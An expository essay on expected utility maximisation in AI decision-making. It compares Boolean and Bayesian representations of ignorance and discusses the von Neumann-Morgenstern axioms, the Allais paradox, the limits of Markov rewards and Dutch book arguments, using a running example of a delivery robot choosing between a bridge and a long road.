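# Expected utility maximisation in AI systems, and Boolean and Bayesian ways of representing ignorance

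## States, outcomes and two ways of not knowing

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions when their results are uncertain. An agent that follows it gives each way the world might be a probability and each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. For every action, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and it takes the action with the highest average. The rule grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about the value of gambles. It is now the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy, and engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to design machines that pursue goals.

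Expected utility maximisation needs probabilities, and a machine does not always have good ones. Its designers can have it store a bare list of the possibilities, or attach a probability to each one anyway. A bare list is a Boolean representation of ignorance, named after the logician George Boole, because each possibility is either in or out. A list with probabilities is a Bayesian representation, named after Thomas Bayes, as is the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Unlike Bayesian decision theory, Boolean decision theory is not an established school. The nearest thing to it is what Dubois calls "Boolean possibility theory" in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*.

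### States, actions and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 distinguished states, outcomes and actions. A state is a complete description of the facts that matter to a decision and that the agent may not know. An outcome (Savage's word was "consequence") is what the agent ends up with. An action is a function from states to outcomes, so an action and a state together determine exactly one outcome. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone on the way to an appointment, who can walk and arrive a little late, or take the bus and arrive early if the traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. The state here is the traffic, which the traveller doesn't know when choosing.

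Delivery robots are a common example in AI. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe one that carries packages, mail and coffee around an office (in the section *Prototypical Applications*). In the section *One-Off Decisions*, the robot chooses between a short route, on which it may fall down the stairs, and a longer, safer one. It can also put on protective pads. The example is simpler with a bridge instead of stairs and no pads. A robot has to deliver a parcel across a river, and it can take a bridge or a long road. The bridge is either sound or weak, and the robot does not know which. The utilities are as follows.

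| | The bridge is sound | The bridge is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 | −40 |
| Take the long road | 4 | 4 |

If the robot takes the bridge, it delivers the parcel quickly if the bridge is sound and falls into the river if it is weak. The long road is slow whatever the condition of the bridge. Thoma has a table of the same shape for a person deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy, where staying in the home town means life as usual in both columns.

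A table like this works only if the states exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Savage also required that the action not causally influence the state. If the robot's own weight could crack the bridge, "weak" has to mean "would not hold this robot", which is true or false before the robot sets off. The value of an outcome must also not depend on the agent's beliefs about the state, so the robot must not value fast delivery less because the bridge looks dangerous. The economist Ken Binmore calls this requirement Aesop's principle, presumably after the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

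The states need not describe everything. Bradley points out that a decision about an umbrella depends on the probability of rain but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars, and that no real agent could list every feature of the world. The table therefore leaves out the colour of the bridge. Somebody has to judge what is relevant before doing any calculation.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

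Probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the states in a table add up to 1. How well an agent can justify a particular set of probabilities depends on its information. Decision theorists have names for the different cases but do not agree on them. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) starts from a scheme that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. In that scheme, an agent faces "certainty" if it knows what each action will lead to, "risk" if it knows the probability of each result, and "uncertainty" if it does not know these probabilities. Bradley's 2014 introduction instead uses "uncertainty" for an agent that can reach its own judgement about the probabilities, and "ignorance" for one that knows nothing about the states.

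Suppose engineers have tested a thousand bridges of the same design as the robot's bridge and found thirty of them weak. If the robot has that record and nothing sets this bridge apart from the others, it faces risk, with a 3 per cent chance that the bridge is weak. If there is no such record, but an engineer has looked at the bridge and put the chance at one in ten, the robot faces uncertainty in Bradley's sense. If the engineer will say only that the chance is between 2 and 30 per cent, the robot faces ambiguity, because it has some information but not enough to support a single number. Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If the robot has only a map with a bridge on it, it is in ignorance.

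Bradley and Drechsler think the difference between these cases is real, and not only a matter of how confident people feel. Suppose one person has tossed a coin 1,000 times and is satisfied that it is fair, while another has a coin of unknown bias. The first can confidently give the probability of heads as one-half. The second may reasonably feel unable to settle on any number, and may regard every probability of heads as admissible. Bradley and Drechsler are arguing against the view that a single probability function can capture all uncertainty, which they describe as the default in statistics, economics and philosophy. A Bayesian can reply that the probability for the next toss was never meant to represent all of a person's uncertainty about the coin, since the two people would also change their minds at very different speeds if the next ten tosses all came up heads. This is correct, but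 it assumes that the second person has some opinion about how likely each possible bias is, which Bradley and Drechsler doubt.

### A set or a probability

In the Boolean representation, the robot's memory holds a set with two members, sound and weak. Neither member has a weight, so it makes no sense to ask whether the bridge is more likely to be sound. New information can only remove members, so if an inspector clears the bridge, the set shrinks to "sound". A statement about the bridge is surely true if it holds in every state in the set, surely false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. Dubois warns against confusing two kinds of set. The set of languages that a person speaks, say English and French, is a real collection, and the person speaks both. If all we know about someone's nationality at birth is that it was English or French, the set again has two members, but only one is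 right, and the set describes our information rather than the person. The robot's set is of the second kind, since the bridge is not both sound and weak.

In the Bayesian representation, the robot's memory holds a number p, the probability that the bridge is weak. The probability that it is sound is 1 − p. A value of 0 or 1 means that the robot has ruled out one of the states. A value in between means that the robot lacks information, not that the bridge is partly weak. Poole and Mackworth, in *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, illustrate this with one toss of a fair die. Alice has seen a six. She tells Bob only that the number is even, and she tells Chris nothing. Their probabilities for a six are 1, 1/3 and 1/6, and all three are right, because this kind of probability depends on the information a person has and is not a property of the die. On this view, the robot can always have a p, however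 little information it has.

The idea of representing ignorance as a set of possible states comes from logic. In *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, Dubois and Prade (1994) observe that a logical knowledge base, which is a collection of sentences, implicitly picks out the states in which all those sentences are true. By contrast, a Bayesian network, a graph that AI researchers use to store probabilities compactly, encodes a single distribution over the same states. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka also built his logic of knowledge and belief on a set of open possibilities, and roboticists arrived at the same idea. In *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, LaValle (2020) distinguishes nondeterministic and probabilistic models that a robot can have of its surroundings, and sums up the nondeterministic one as "I have no idea what nature will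 do".

The probability side is older. Pierre-Simon Laplace assigned probabilities by counting cases, giving each an equal share when there was no reason to believe one more likely than another. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey was the first to derive expected utility from axioms about preferences. He treated a probability as a degree of belief, revealed by what a person is willing to do. Bruno de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket worth one euro if the event happens. Savage then derived utilities and probabilities together from conditions on preference.

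LaValle's probabilistic model is more demanding than Ramsey's or de Finetti's. His slogan for it is "I have been observing nature and gathering statistics", and he calls it dangerous to draw conclusions from a uniform distribution that a designer chose for lack of data. An engineer who follows him will use probabilities where there are measurements and a set of possibilities where there are none, while a thorough Bayesian will use probabilities in both cases. Much of the disagreement over the two representations is therefore about cases without measurements, such as a robot that has only a map.

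Boole himself would not have recognised the division between Boolean and Bayesian approaches. According to its full title, his 1854 book *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* aims to found the theories of both logic and probabilities. In a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, he wrote that "Probability is expectation founded upon partial knowledge", a definition that a Bayesian could accept.

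### Missing information and variability

Dubois's case for sets starts by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty, variability and missing information. The daily quantity of rain in Siena varies, and anyone with a rain gauge can estimate how often it takes each value. The birth date of the president of Brazil is a constant, and people who are unsure of it lack information. A few know the date, most could give an interval, and some have no idea. Statistics on the birth dates of other presidents don't help much. Dubois concludes that probability distributions express variability well but require a lot of information, while sets express missing information well but are often crude.

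Whether the bridge is sound or weak is a fixed fact, like the president's birthday, and does not change from day to day as rain does. Variability comes in only if the robot treats the bridge as one of many similar bridges, some of them weak, and that helps to the extent that the others really are similar. A Bayesian can still put a probability on the bridge or the birthday, just as Alice, Bob and Chris had probabilities about a die that had already landed. But Dubois's distinction shows that a p of one-half can come from a long record in which half of the bridges were weak or from no record at all, and one cannot tell which from the number alone.

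Dubois and Prade also argue that a single probability distribution misdescribes ignorance. Suppose the robot's list has three states, in which the bridge is sound, rusted or rotten, and the robot has no information about which state the bridge is in. The statements "it is rusted" and "it is rusted or rotten" are then both unknown, and a set represents them in the same way. A probability distribution cannot give them the same number unless "rotten" has probability zero, which would mean ruling out rot without grounds. The mathematics is correct, but a Bayesian will not see the result as a defect. "It is rusted or rotten" is true in two of the open states, so it can hardly be less likely than "it is rusted", which is true in only one of them. It seems odd to ask for a representation that leaves this out.

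Whether that answer is good enough depends partly on what the representation is for. Bayesians have often argued that people represent uncertainty in order to make decisions, and that decisions call for probabilities. Dubois, Prade and Smets (1996) object that some reasoning, such as revising one's beliefs, happens without any decision in view. They conclude that representing knowledge and making decisions are separate tasks and may need separate tools. They want to represent knowledge with two numbers for each statement, where a Bayesian uses one, because total ignorance should look the same however many alternatives there are. When the agent has to act, it can convert its beliefs into betting probabilities. They therefore consider it consistent to be Bayesian about decisions but not about representing knowledge.

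Under this proposal, the robot would store "sound or weak" on the way to the river and work out a p only at the fork in the road. If it makes one choice and then stops, an observer could not distinguish it from a robot that had stored the same p from the start. The proposal makes a practical difference when information arrives before the fork, because one robot may then revise the set of possibilities while the other revises p. The designers would still have to specify how to get from the set to the number, which raises the earlier question about the robot that has only a map.

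### Three meanings of incompleteness

A machine's picture of its problem can be incomplete in three ways. The machine may not know which of the states on its list holds, its list may omit the true state, or its designers may have specified only part of its objective. A machine can have any of these problems without the others.

Savage illustrated uncertainty about the state with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. She knows what each action leads to with a good egg and with a rotten one, and how much she would like each result, so she is unsure only whether the egg is good. Bradley and Drechsler call this state uncertainty, and it is the robot's situation as the table describes it. They distinguish it from option uncertainty, in which the agent doesn't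 know what an action would lead to even if it knows the state. The long road might be jammed, for instance. A designer can often deal with that by splitting the states more finely, into "sound bridge, clear road", "sound bridge, jammed road" and so on, but this makes the list longer and gives the agent more to be unsure about.

Now suppose a flood has carried the bridge away. The robot with a set has excluded the truth, because its set contains only "sound" and "weak". The robot with a probability has excluded it too, because p and 1 − p add up to 1, which leaves no probability for the flood, so no value of p is correct. Savage knew about this problem and contrasted small worlds, where you can "look before you leap" because you can list every contingency in advance, with grand worlds, where you have to "cross the bridge when you come to it". Bradley and Drechsler call the problem state space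 uncertainty. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) found similar ideas under many other headings, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and the "small worlds problem" in decision theory. They also found that writers on entrepreneurship call it "Knightian uncertainty", which is confusing because elsewhere the phrase refers to missing probabilities over a complete list of possibilities.

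Adding a third column labelled "something else" corrects the list, but the designers do not know what utility to write in it and have very little to base a probability on. This fits Bradley and Drechsler's general thesis that one kind of uncertainty can often replace another, but only by becoming more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

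The utilities can be incomplete too. The table lists 10, −40 and 4, but the designers may never have decided how bad it is to lose a parcel compared with delivering it late, and −40 may be a guess. Even if the robot had an accurate list of states and inspected the bridge to learn which one holds, the −40 would be just as doubtful. Bradley and Drechsler call this ethical uncertainty, meaning that the agent cannot assign precise utilities to the outcomes. A precise objective can also be the wrong one for the people it affects. In Poole and Mackworth's example of aircraft maintenance, one may hope that the utility function rewards safety, but the function in use often rewards the company's profit and counts accidents as a cost.

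## Utility functions and reward functions

The robot's table gives 10 to a quick delivery, 4 to a slow one and −40 to a fall into the river, but so far these numbers are only guesses. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles are enough to determine the numbers, as long as the preferences are consistent in four ways. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst is not enough, because the ranking doesn't show whether a slow delivery is nearly as good as a quick one or nearly as bad as a fall. The decision whether to cross a bridge that might be weak depends on this.

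### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In this theory, a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, unlike Savage, took the probabilities as given. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C can themselves be gambles. The four axioms are as follows.

| Axiom | Condition, for all gambles A, B and C |
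|---|---|
| Completeness | A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every p between 0 and 1 (excluding 0 and 1) |
| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some p the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B |

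Completeness requires a person to have a view about how any two options compare, though that view can be indifference, as when someone likes an apple and a banana equally. Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Continuity means that when one option ranks between two others, there is some probability at which a gamble between the better and the worse is just as good as the middle one.

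Independence is less obvious. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a weighted coin. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate", however the coin is weighted. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a reason. Suppose somebody has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. If it landed tails, the person gets chocolate either way, and if it landed heads, they would rather have chosen the apple.

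According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble equals the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C)

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no preference, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was hotter.

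The proof is also a recipe for finding the numbers. The designers of the robot give the best outcome, a quick delivery, a utility of 1 and the worst, a fall, a utility of 0. Then they ask themselves which p would make them indifferent between a slow delivery for certain and a gamble that gives a quick delivery with probability p and a fall otherwise. Continuity guarantees that there is an answer. If it is 0.88, a slow delivery has a utility of 0.88. Multiplying by 50 and subtracting 40 turns 1, 0 and 0.88 into the numbers in the table, 10, −40 and 4, and the calculation agrees with the gamble:

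0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−40) = 8.8 − 4.8 = 4

The 4 therefore means that the designers would accept at most a 12 per cent chance of losing the robot in the river to avoid the long road. They can check that percentage much more easily than a bare 4. If they would accept only 1 per cent, they should replace the 4 with 9.5.

An example shows why the average is the right way to score a gamble. Take a gamble with equal chances of a quick and a slow delivery. By independence, the designers can replace the slow delivery with the 0.88 gamble that they consider exactly as good. This gives a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94 of the best, which is also the average utility of the original gamble. Every gamble reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and a larger chance is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically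 defined utility as the thing it is legitimate to average.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, the ratio of 10 to 4 has no meaning. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every scale. For example, the step from a fall to a slow delivery is 44 points and the step from a slow to a quick delivery is 6, so the first step is about 7.3 times the second on any scale.

### Risk aversion and the Allais paradox

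Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this example to explain the usual account of risk aversion, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Two million dollars is better than $900,000 but less than twice as good, so the graph of utility against money is concave, meaning that it flattens as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the certain sum has a utility of about 949, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 707 (half of 1,414). Someone with this utility function would take any certain sum above $500,000 over the gamble.

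A curved utility function explains caution about money, parcels or anything else one can count. But expected utility theory does not allow caution about utility itself, because it defines the utility of a gamble as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The French economist Maurice Allais objected to this in 1953. In the usual version of his example, a person draws one of a hundred tickets and faces two separate choices.

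| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice, because a million is certain, and the risky option in the second, because they will probably get nothing anyway and might as well try for five million. No utility function fits both answers, however it is curved, because the first requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

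The main reply is that these people are making a mistake. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same for both options, so they give no reason to prefer either one. The remaining eleven tickets are identical in the two choices. Savage admitted that he first answered as most people do, but changed his mind after setting out the tickets in a table like this one. Another argument concerns planning. Suppose one of these people learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven before choosing. Both decisions are then between a certain million and ten chances in eleven of five million. A person who ignores what the other tickets would have paid will answer the same way both times, and so will abandon one of the two original plans.

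Defenders of the common pattern answer that regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million a worse outcome than getting nothing after a long shot. If "nothing with regret" is a separate outcome, the preferences satisfy independence after all. But if outcomes can be split this freely, almost any behaviour can be made consistent with the axioms. Regret is also a weak reason to build the pattern into a delivery robot, which feels no disappointment, although its designers may care about a customer's disappointment.

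### From utility to reward

A utility function scores a whole outcome, while a reward function gives a number after each step. Engineers usually write a reward function in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error. The machine looks for behaviour that makes the expected sum of rewards large. Engineers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, conjectured in his reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

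Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles whose outcomes are histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One can then define the reward for a further step t as the resulting change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. If the empty history has utility zero, the rewards along any history add up to its utility. The hypothesis is therefore true, almost trivially, for any goal that satisfies the four axioms.

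However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Engineers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures and t a step that could come before either of them. The axiom requires indifference between two gambles:

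[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

Here ~ means "exactly as good as", and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step. The axiom means that the difference in utility between t-then-A and t-then-B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are tosses of a fair coin. One gives t-then-A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives t-then-B on heads and A on tails. Someone indifferent between them does not mind which future step t delays.

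Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r, with a discount γ, such that the expected value of u represents the preferences and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of the empty history is 0. Suppose the robot first drives to the river, with a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9, and then delivers the parcel, with a reward of 10. Nothing follows the delivery, so the delivery alone has a utility of 10, and the whole history has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the robot instead waits at the river for a reward of 0, the whole history has a utility of −1. The delivery alone has a utility 10 higher than waiting alone, and putting the drive before each reduces that difference to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

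The recursion covers the forms of reward that engineers commonly use. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a γ of 1 gives a plain total, and a γ of 0 cuts off everything that comes later, as at the end of a game. The reward function is fixed except for its unit, so its zero point cannot be chosen freely. Adding 50 to all three outcomes in the robot's table would change nothing, but adding 5 to the reward for every step can change what the robot does, because routes with more steps would gain more.

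### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose the robot passes two junctions on every trip, and its designers want it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order, for instance to spread the wear on its wheels. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. The two acceptable patterns earn a + d and b + c, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. The totals in each pair add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable patterns cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

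This is a version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which also describes a grid where a robot should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Both examples cause trouble because the right action in one place depends on what the robot does elsewhere. Bowling and colleagues point out that preferences like these violate the fifth axiom. After a left turn the designers prefer a right turn next, and after a right turn they prefer a left, but a non-negative γ cannot reverse a preference. The problem disappears if the robot's present situation includes a memory of its first turn. A reward that depends only on the latest step can then favour a turn in the opposite direction.

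How common such goals are depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a single policy, meaning a rule that fixes the action in every situation, a suitable reward always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the reward can be +1 whenever the machine does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But an engineer who can write that reward already knows what the machine should do. Skalse and Abate set a harder test, which requires the reward to rank all policies in the right order. They argue that this is the test that matters because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

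Abel and colleagues tested an intermediate definition by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and checking whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion without one rose as the policies in a set became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than people's actual goals, so the proportions mean little. The method of checking is more useful. It turns the goal into linear inequalities and, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none.

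The method needs a full description of the environment, and a reward that works in one building may fail in the next. Abel and colleagues proved that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. One such goal is Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". It concerns what the robot could do rather than what it does, and what it could do depends on the layout of the building. For any one building, the designers could penalise the places from which the robot can't return, but they would need a new list of those places for every building.

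Caution is also hard to express. A person can be cautious about money by having a curved utility function. The equivalent for a robot would be to replace its reward function with another whose total is, say, the square root of the first total. Skalse and Abate proved that this is impossible when γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. In that case, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals differ only in unit and zero point. This is because a cautious agent's attitude to the next gamble can depend on how much reward it has already collected, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

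Memory helps here too. If the robot keeps a running total x of its original rewards, without discounting, its designers can replace the next reward y with √(x + y) − √x. The new rewards then add up to the square root of the final total. This is the history-dependent reward again, except that the robot needs to remember only one number. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception to their theorem. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each place, the robot's position already reveals its past, so curved totals are possible without extra memory.

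Some kinds of caution cannot be expressed as an expected sum of rewards, even if the agent has memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, but it cannot see the first reward when it chooses. Bowling and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to what the agent can see. This works in their example, but a variance penalty also conflicts with independence, which memory cannot fix. With a penalty of three times the variance, a 10 per cent chance of 1 and otherwise 0 scores 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, which is worse than 0 for certain. The agent would therefore refuse a chance of winning 1 even though it had nothing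 to lose.

### Weakening the axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and add only memorylessness, which says that the past makes no difference to which of two futures is better. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. This resembles Bowling and colleagues' recursion, except that m(t) can be greater than 1, so a step can make everything after it more important. If the robot picks up a second parcel for the same address, a multiplier of 2 doubles both the utility gained by arriving safely and the utility lost by falling. The plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity, which fixes every multiplier at 1.

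For some goals, only the final position matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics or diving. The utility of a history is then the value of its final position minus the value of its starting position, so all routes between the same two positions are equally good.

A more drastic change is to give up continuity. Mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the other three axioms still yield utilities, but that each utility may be a list of numbers instead of one. The lists are ordered lexicographically, as words are in a dictionary, so the second numbers matter only if the first are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply Hausner's result to machines that act over many steps, with safety in mind. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without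 it.

Suppose people sometimes sit under the robot's bridge, and the designers consider a collapse this bad. The question that gave 0.88 now has no answer, because even a gamble with a 0.999999 chance of a quick delivery is worse than a certain slow delivery. In place of −40, the robot needs utilities with two parts. It first compares the probabilities that nobody gets hurt, and it compares speed only when these are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, under an assumption about discounting, there is still a policy that depends only on the present situation and is best from every starting point. They contrast this with constrained problems, in which a machine maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. In those problems, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the machine starts.

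They acknowledge that there may be few goals that people would never trade against each other. Two real routes also almost never have exactly the same probability of an accident, so speed would hardly ever influence the robot's choice. If the long road were safer by one chance in a billion, the robot would have to take it even if the trip lasted a week. The designers could treat slightly different risks as equal, but many small differences can add up to a large one, so the preferences may no longer be transitive.

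### The dispute over a single number

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls the reward hypothesis the third dogma, but concedes that it hardly deserves the name, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has guided much successful research. David Abel also co-wrote the 2021 and 2023 papers, and all three papers accept the same mathematics. The 2024 paper argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, whether or not it does. It questions completeness most. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it is hard to say what unit could be used to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. The paper also cites the Allais paradox against independence.

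Goals that combine several aims give a further reason to doubt that one number is enough. Bowling and colleagues discuss the example of an autonomous taxi, which has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does so too. With a few trivial exceptions, a single Markov reward therefore cannot represent a rule that maximises the worst-served aim, counts how many aims reach a threshold, or improves punctuality only once safety is good enough.

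Defenders of reward functions can answer some of these objections by questioning the goals. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected number of collisions at or below 1. One plan gives 5 parcels and 1 collision, and another gives 8 parcels and 1.5 collisions. The designers prefer the first because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all. This halves the expected numbers to 2.5 parcels and 0.5 collisions for the first plan, and 4 parcels and 0.75 collisions for the second. Both plans are now within the limit, so the designers prefer the second. The toss has nothing to do with the routes, so this reversal violates independence. Probably no one who wanted a limit on collisions wanted this, so the example may count against the designers' rule rather than against reward functions.

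Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence that people often break the axioms by distinguishing having a goal from pursuing it well. A person can have consistent aims and still choose badly. This reply works better for the Allais paradox than for incomparable values, since someone who cannot rank justice against happiness need not be making an error. Defenders of the axioms can add that a machine must act even when its designers have no view, though it can do so without a complete ranking.

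The alternatives to Markov rewards also have limitations. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. These include reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "eventually deliver the parcel and never enter the river". Five of the methods, including these two and long-run average reward, can each express some goal that the other four cannot. A few of the 17 are at least as expressive as all those ranked below them, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise them in practice. They also observe that many systems that learn a reward from human judgements assume it is Markov. If the people's goal does not have that form, such a system will still produce a reward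 function, but it will not rank behaviour as they would.

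## One probability distribution and the average it gives

If P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of action a in that state, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. In the robot's table, p is the probability that the bridge is weak, so the expected utility of taking the bridge is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−40) = 10 − 50p

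The long road is worth 4 whatever p is, so the bridge is better when 10 − 50p is greater than 4, or when p is below 0.12. This is the 12 per cent risk that the designers were willing to accept when they gave a slow delivery a utility of 4.

| What the robot has to go on | p | Expected utility of the bridge | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record of 1,000 similar bridges, 30 of them weak | 0.03 | 8.5 | Bridge |
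| An engineer's estimate of one in ten | 0.10 | 5 | Bridge |
| An engineer's range of 2 to 30 per cent | 0.02 to 0.30 | 9 to −5 | Depends on p |
| A map | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the last two rows, the robot's information doesn't supply a number. Bayesians think the robot should have one anyway, and they have two main arguments for this.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays one euro if the event happens. He argued in the 1930s that these prices must obey the laws of probability. Otherwise an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money in every state. Philosophers call this a Dutch book.

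Suppose someone prices a ticket on "the bridge is weak" at 15 cents and a ticket on "the bridge is sound" at 90 cents. An opponent sells this person both tickets for €1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person gets back €1 and loses 5 cents. If the prices were 10 and 80 cents, the opponent would buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect €1.

The same method works against someone who tries to express ignorance by giving the same price to every statement they can neither confirm nor rule out. Suppose that price is 50 cents, and the bridge may be sound, rusted or rotten. The opponent sells the person one ticket on "rusted" and one on "rotten", and buys from them a ticket on "rusted or rotten". The person has now paid €1 and received 50 cents. If the bridge is sound, no ticket pays. If it is rusted or rotten, the person collects €1 on one ticket and owes €1 on the ticket they sold. They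 lose 50 cents in all three states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds a converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955: if the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The article also includes the objections that a person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever opponent. Another objection, from the philosopher Alan Hájek, is that inconsistent prices also make a guaranteed gain possible if the two parties swap sides in each bet. He showed that the argument can survive this if we assume that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as those they consider fair.

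For a delivery robot, taking the bridge instead of the road is like paying 44 for a ticket that pays 50 if the bridge is sound. The robot gains 6 if the bridge is sound and loses 44 if it is weak. Nobody offers the robot the opposite bet, so this decision depends only on whether p is above or below 0.12.

De Finetti's argument also assumes that people have a single price at which they would both buy and sell. In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Dubois traces the Bayesian insistence on one distribution to this assumption. The statistician Peter Walley dropped the assumption, so in his approach someone might pay at most 2 cents for a ticket on "weak", sell one for at least 30 cents, and do nothing at prices in between. De Finetti's argument shows that anyone who quotes a single price for buying and selling each ticket should make those prices probabilities, but not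 that everyone should quote such prices.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's argument starts from preferences between actions instead of prices. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, he needed six conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
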